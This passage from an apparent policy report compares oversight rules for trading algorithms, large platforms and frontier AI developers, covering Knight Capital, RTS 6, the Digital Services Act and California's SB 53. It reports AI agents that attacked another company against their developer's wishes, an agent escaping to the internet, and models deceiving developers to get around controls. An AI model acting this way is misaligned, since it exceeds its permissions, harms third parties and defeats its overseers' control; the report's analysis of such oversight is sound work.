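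It is less clear how much power the safety staff have. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a safety group made recommendations, the company's leaders could reject them, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. That is more authority than the fairness teams at recommender companies had, but less than those companies' lawyers, who could simply refuse. The bank studies suggest that a job title matters less than whether anyone has to listen to the person who holds it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes going further. It argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. The paper says the company is still working towards a full "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power.

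### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known optimistic case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread through the economy about as gradually, because organizations take years to change how they work. This would give people time to find and fix faults. They also argue that engineers can control AI without making a model's goals perfectly safe, by using the monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs that already limit other dangerous systems.

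They also think markets help, because customers avoid products that don't work safely. One of their examples is self-driving cars, where Waymo started carefully and prospered, while its rival Cruise collapsed after a serious accident.

Much of the evidence from trading supports them. Citigroup's hard blocks limited the damage without requiring any understanding of the trader, and OpenAI's 35-second halt is the same kind of tool. But slow adoption protects only the people who adopt slowly. The July 2026 agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use them. Customers also can't punish a harm they don't see. Car crashes make the news, but Meta earned money from scam ads for years without losing many users.

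Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claim. In a guide to the essay, published in September 2025, they explained that "normal" didn't mean harmless or predictable. That November they wrote a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. Both sides agreed that nobody had solved how to align AI with human intentions, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed systems that matched people at nearly everything, but they disagreed, mainly, about how likely that was. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up AI research counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slower change, though research inside a company can accelerate long before hospitals or banks change how they work.

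### Russell's warning from the feeds

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a recommendation system that learns to maximize clicks can show people what they already like, but can also change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme views are more predictable, so the system may push users towards extremes even if nobody at the company intends it. He reasoned that if such simple software can do so much damage with a slightly wrong objective, far more capable software could do much worse.

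His account of the feeds is the weak point. In 2018 Facebook's ranking mostly predicted people's next reactions, and nothing in the leaked documents shows it learning to reshape users over months. The 2020 chronological-feed experiment also found no detectable effect on polarization. The best-documented harm came from publishers and parties that adapted to the ranking and from managers who declined to change it, which points to incentives more than to software escaping its owners' control.

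But Russell's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on that mechanism. In the small model by De Pasquale and colleagues, opinions moved to the extremes under a fixed rule that involved no learning. Agents trained by reinforcement learning are also much closer than any feed to what he described, because they do learn long sequences of actions that raise a reward. In July 2026, agents pursued an assigned task by attacking another company, against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI shut them down once it found them, and a person manually stopped the September run. Russell's deeper worry is about a system capable enough to prevent people from stopping it, and neither incident involved one.

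## Can outside rules make companies keep control?

Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in August 2012, more than a year after the firm became subject to a federal rule meant to prevent such failures. The firm had reviewed its controls, and its chief executive had signed a certificate about them. Trading firms, large platforms and AI companies now all face outside rules, but few of those rules act directly on the software.

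### What trading firms must do

The US "market access rule" applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders to an exchange. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, in the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject an order if:

- it would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit
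- its price or size is outside set bounds
- it appears to duplicate another order

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule lets the firm choose how high to set each limit, but the SEC can later judge whether the controls were "reasonably designed".

Europe's equivalent, known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out duties for each stage of an algorithm's life:

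1. The firm tests the algorithm away from its live systems.
2. Someone chosen by senior management approves the launch and any substantial update. The firm records who made each material change and who approved it.
3. Before launch, the firm limits the number of instruments, orders and trading venues the algorithm can use, and the positions it can build up.
4. Once the algorithm is live, automatic checks block orders that are too large or badly priced, and alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.
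5. Every year the firm assesses its algorithms and controls. It also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months.

RTS 6 also requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on. If Knight had set one at 10,000 trades, its router would have reached the limit in about seven seconds at its average rate, and Knight would have lost about $1 million instead of $460 million.

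RTS 6 had applied in Britain for more than four years when Citigroup's trader created a $444 billion basket by mistake. It requires firms to block orders of "uncommonly large" value, but firms decide what that means, so a firm can have every required limit and still set them too high. Citigroup had set its hard limit on a single order at $2 billion.

### What Knight's chief executive signed

Knight's compliance, business and technology staff listed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that the firm complied with the market access rule. According to the SEC, they didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or properly ask whether the firm needed more controls.

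The list was also incomplete. A September 2011 draft left out a trading group that produced a significant share of Knight's orders. The desk that lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 wasn't added until July 2012, weeks before the much larger loss. Staff who carried out later reviews had to spend considerable time correcting the list before they could evaluate anything. They also disagreed about whether the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that controls existed.

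In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. The rule required a stronger statement, that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error but still treated it as a violation.

Better wording would probably have changed nothing. The chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements all believed that the certificate confirmed compliance. They would presumably have signed the correct wording too, and it would have been false. A certificate can improve control if the person signing it is worried enough to ask what might be missing. The chief executive signed this one despite knowing that staff were still revising the description of the controls.

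Knight had some excuse for misjudging what the rule required. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule and that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on it. The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to examine its software development, order routers, capital limits and incident procedures. A similar examination in 2011 might have found the unprotected router, but the rule didn't require an outside review.

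### Ten firms under review

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is better evidence of how such rules work in ordinary times, because it wasn't prompted by a disaster at the firms it covered. The British regulator examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It read their yearly self-assessments, requested data and met with them.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. Most kept a complete inventory of their algorithms. The best inventories recorded what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it and which markets it traded in. The FCA expects firms to keep an inventory, although the articles of RTS 6 on testing and controls don't explicitly require one.

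The weaknesses mostly concerned people and procedures. Some firms had outdated policies or hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for the pre-trade controls. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the algorithms, but some didn't know enough about algorithmic trading to challenge the traders effectively.

Some firms hadn't clearly defined a "material" change. This is a serious gap because RTS 6 requires a review only for material changes, so an engineer who thinks a change is minor can skip the review. Knight's reuse of an old flag might have looked minor. Some of the ten firms avoided the problem by sending every change to a senior manager, and some checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

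The review suggests that firms comply more consistently with a duty to install automatic limits than with a duty to understand them and assign responsibility for them. But it covered only ten firms, and the FCA doesn't say that it tested the controls by sending faulty orders itself. The review also had no comparison group of firms outside the rules, so it can't show that RTS 6 led firms to install the controls. A firm that trades with its own money has a strong motive to install them anyway.

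The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. It also used attestations with two of the ten, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). An attestation is a formal statement that a firm has done or will do something, so this approach, like the US rule, partly depends on the signer telling the truth. By that September the FCA had made no further data requests, but it had published the review only about a month earlier.

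On November 2, 2026, almost nine years after RTS 6 took effect, the FCA updated its findings on wholesale banks, which serve companies and financial institutions. *Wholesale banks supervision* (FCA, 2026) lists "algo trading controls" first among its resilience topics. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the regulator found failures leading to "undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions". The rules evidently don't prevent every failure, but the warning doesn't show whether failures have become more or less common.

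### Europe's rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the serious risks their services create, including those from their recommender systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The law sets no limit on how much harmful material a feed may recommend.

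The European Commission, which enforces these duties, issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025. It fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor ad archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. None of these violations concerned how X ranks posts.

Cases in 2026 dealt more directly with ranking. AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026) lists two earlier preliminary findings against TikTok, and MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports a finding about Instagram and Facebook.

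| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Checkmarks, ad archive, data for researchers | Fine |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design, including personalized recommendations | Finding of a violation |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |
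| December 2026 | Meta | Scam ads | Preliminary finding |

The November case is the most direct test of whether the Act can change a ranking system. The European Commission announced it in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, objecting that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported that EU officials called the case their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations and, as far as they knew, the first anywhere.

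Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports a finding that TikTok can still contest before the Commission makes a decision, although the headline sounds like an order. No decision under the Act is publicly known to have changed how a platform scores posts. Companies may have quietly adjusted their rankings to avoid such a decision, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

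The closest thing to a forced change came in October 2025, when a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice when they reopened the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal. The order gave users more control over which feed they saw but did not change the scoring in the profiled feed.

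The findings against TikTok and Meta also suggest that a company can assess a risk without reducing it. Martin reported that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that the risk of scam ads stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta hasn't yet had its chance to answer, and scammers change their methods, so the risk could have stayed level even if Meta did a lot to reduce it. Knight's staff, by contrast, never identified the risk from the router.

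Large fines could still make the Act effective. The maximum is 6 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue. Suppose that the EU supplies a fifth of Meta's revenue and that ads for scams and banned goods bring in a tenth of that, close to Meta's own worldwide estimate for 2024. Those ads would then earn 2 percent of worldwide revenue a year, and the maximum fine would equal three years of that revenue. That would be a strong deterrent if the regulator acted promptly, but it weakens the longer the regulator takes. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding.

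### Three American AI laws

The United States has no federal equivalent for frontier AI companies, but three states have passed laws.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

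New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also has a $500 million revenue threshold. It shortens the normal deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first such requirement in a state law.

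A short deadline is useful only if the definition of an incident covers the events that matter. As enacted, SB 53 counts four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

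The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September 2026 injured nobody, so the company would probably have had to report the incident only if it met the fourth definition. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, but a company less willing to publicize its failures could decide that the law doesn't cover a similar escape. This is a significant weakness because near misses are often the best warning of a worse failure, as Knight's smaller loss in 2011 should have been.

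### The three fields compared

The table shows the main duties under the laws described above. Companies may have other duties under different laws, and many do more than these laws require.

| Duty | Trading | Large platforms in the EU | Frontier AI in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | Required by both rules | None on what a feed recommends | None on what a model does |
| Inventory | Written description of controls in the US; list of algorithms expected by the FCA | No general list of ranking models | No general list of internal models in California |
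| Change approval | A designated person, under RTS 6 | Risk assessment before launching features likely to have a critical impact on risk | The company's own review, under its published framework |
| Incident reports | Security breaches, under RTS 6 | No general duty to report ranking faults | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Outside audit | Not required by either rule; RTS 6 requires an internal audit where the firm has audit staff | Yearly | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 |
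| Personal responsibility | Chief executive's certificate in the US; senior managers' approval under RTS 6 | Head of compliance who reports to the board | No chief executive's certificate in California |

AI companies have the clearest duty to report incidents, and platforms have the most established duty to pay for an outside audit. Only trading firms have to install software that blocks a harmful action before it happens. OpenAI adopted its system for halting a model within 35 seconds on its own initiative, and none of the three state laws requires one like it.

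### Control or paperwork?

One way to judge a duty is to ask whether it would still reduce harm if nobody read the documents. A hard limit would, because the software blocks the order automatically, and so would a throttle. A means of cancelling all orders is slightly weaker, since someone has to decide to use it.

Change approval falls in between. A second check might have saved Knight, but an approver who signs hundreds of changes a week may stop looking closely, as Citigroup's trader did with warnings. Approval works better if software blocks a change until someone other than its author has checked specific things, such as whether every server has the same version.

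An inventory helps a company keep control only indirectly, because other duties depend on it. A firm can't cancel one algorithm's orders if it doesn't know which algorithm sent them, so RTS 6 requires firms to be able to trace every order. Incident reports also help indirectly, since they come too late for the company that had the incident but could warn others if the regulator shares what it learns.

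Audits vary most in value, which depends on the standard the auditor applies. In the US settlement over Meta's housing ads, an outside reviewer checked the results against numerical targets, and ad delivery changed. An auditor who checks only whether a company wrote a thorough risk assessment might have approved Knight's inventory of controls once Knight had added the missing desks. Illinois's audits could have the same problem if they mainly check whether a developer followed its own vague framework.

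Risk assessments and certificates are the closest to pure paperwork, but a company that has described a risk four years in a row can't easily claim later that it didn't know about it. If assessments can become evidence against the company, though, its lawyers may prefer vague ones. Regulators can reduce this incentive by punishing companies more heavily for failing to look for risks than for reporting the ones they found.

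### Cost and secrecy

Companies object that these duties are expensive and take skilled staff away from more useful work. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports the SEC's estimate that 500 brokers and dealers each spend about 160 hours a year complying with the market access rule. Together, they spend about $36 million a year internally and about $10 million on outside hardware and software, or roughly $92,000 per firm. At that rate, ten years of compliance for all 500 firms would cost about as much as Knight lost in 45 minutes.

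The comparison favours the rule, but it assumes that the rule prevents losses, and Knight failed while subject to the rule. The estimate may also leave out part of what firms spend on controls. A fixed cost is a greater burden for a small firm, so RTS 6 adjusts many duties to the size and complexity of the business, and the state AI laws reserve their main duties for large developers.

For those developers, the penalties may be too small to matter. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Under the EU's 6 percent ceiling, a company of that size could be fined $30 million. A developer competing closely with others might pay $1 million to release a model a week earlier, though a public finding that it broke a safety law could cost it much more in lost customers.

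The objection about secrecy is stronger. A trading firm's algorithms are its main asset. A platform that publishes its exact ranking weights helps spammers exploit them, and an AI company that describes a weakness in its containment may help an attacker. California's law lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security, among other things. They must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full versions for five years.

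These are arguments against publication, but a regulator can inspect a system in confidence. Knight had to keep a description of its controls for the SEC's examiners, but did not have to publish it. A harder problem is that the regulator may lack staff who know enough to understand what they see. The FCA found that some trading firms' own compliance departments lacked this knowledge, and a regulator has to recruit from the same small group of people, usually for less pay.

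### What would an AI limit measure?

Trading limits work because every order has a price and a quantity. A computer can multiply them, add the result to the firm's other positions and compare the total with a fixed limit. If a firm has a $10 million limit and $7 million of positions, the computer accepts an order for $2 million and rejects one for $4 million. The check doesn't require anyone to know why the algorithm sent the order.

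An AI model's actions have no common unit like this. An agent could read 10,000 files harmlessly and then do serious damage by sending one password to the wrong person. A limit on the number of actions would stop the file reading but allow the message. The state laws' thresholds of $500 million in revenue and 10²⁶ operations determine which companies and models the laws cover, but they don't limit what a model may do.

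SB 53 instead requires each developer to explain how it defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The market access rule also lets firms choose their limits, but anyone with the records can check whether an order exceeded one. It is much harder to check whether a model has become dangerously good at speeding up AI research. METR and Anthropic looked at the same models in 2026 and disagreed about whether the models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

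Companies can put hard limits on some of an agent's actions, for example by capping the money it spends, restricting the websites it reaches or requiring a person to approve certain commands. These limits are the closest equivalent to pre-trade controls, and a regulator could require them without settling how to measure a model's overall danger. The regulator could also set a maximum time for stopping a model, as RTS 6 sets five seconds for an alert, and use unannounced drills to check that companies meet it. But the hard limits fail if an agent finds a way around its permissions, whereas the algorithms that RTS 6 was written for don't look for ways past the firm's own checks.
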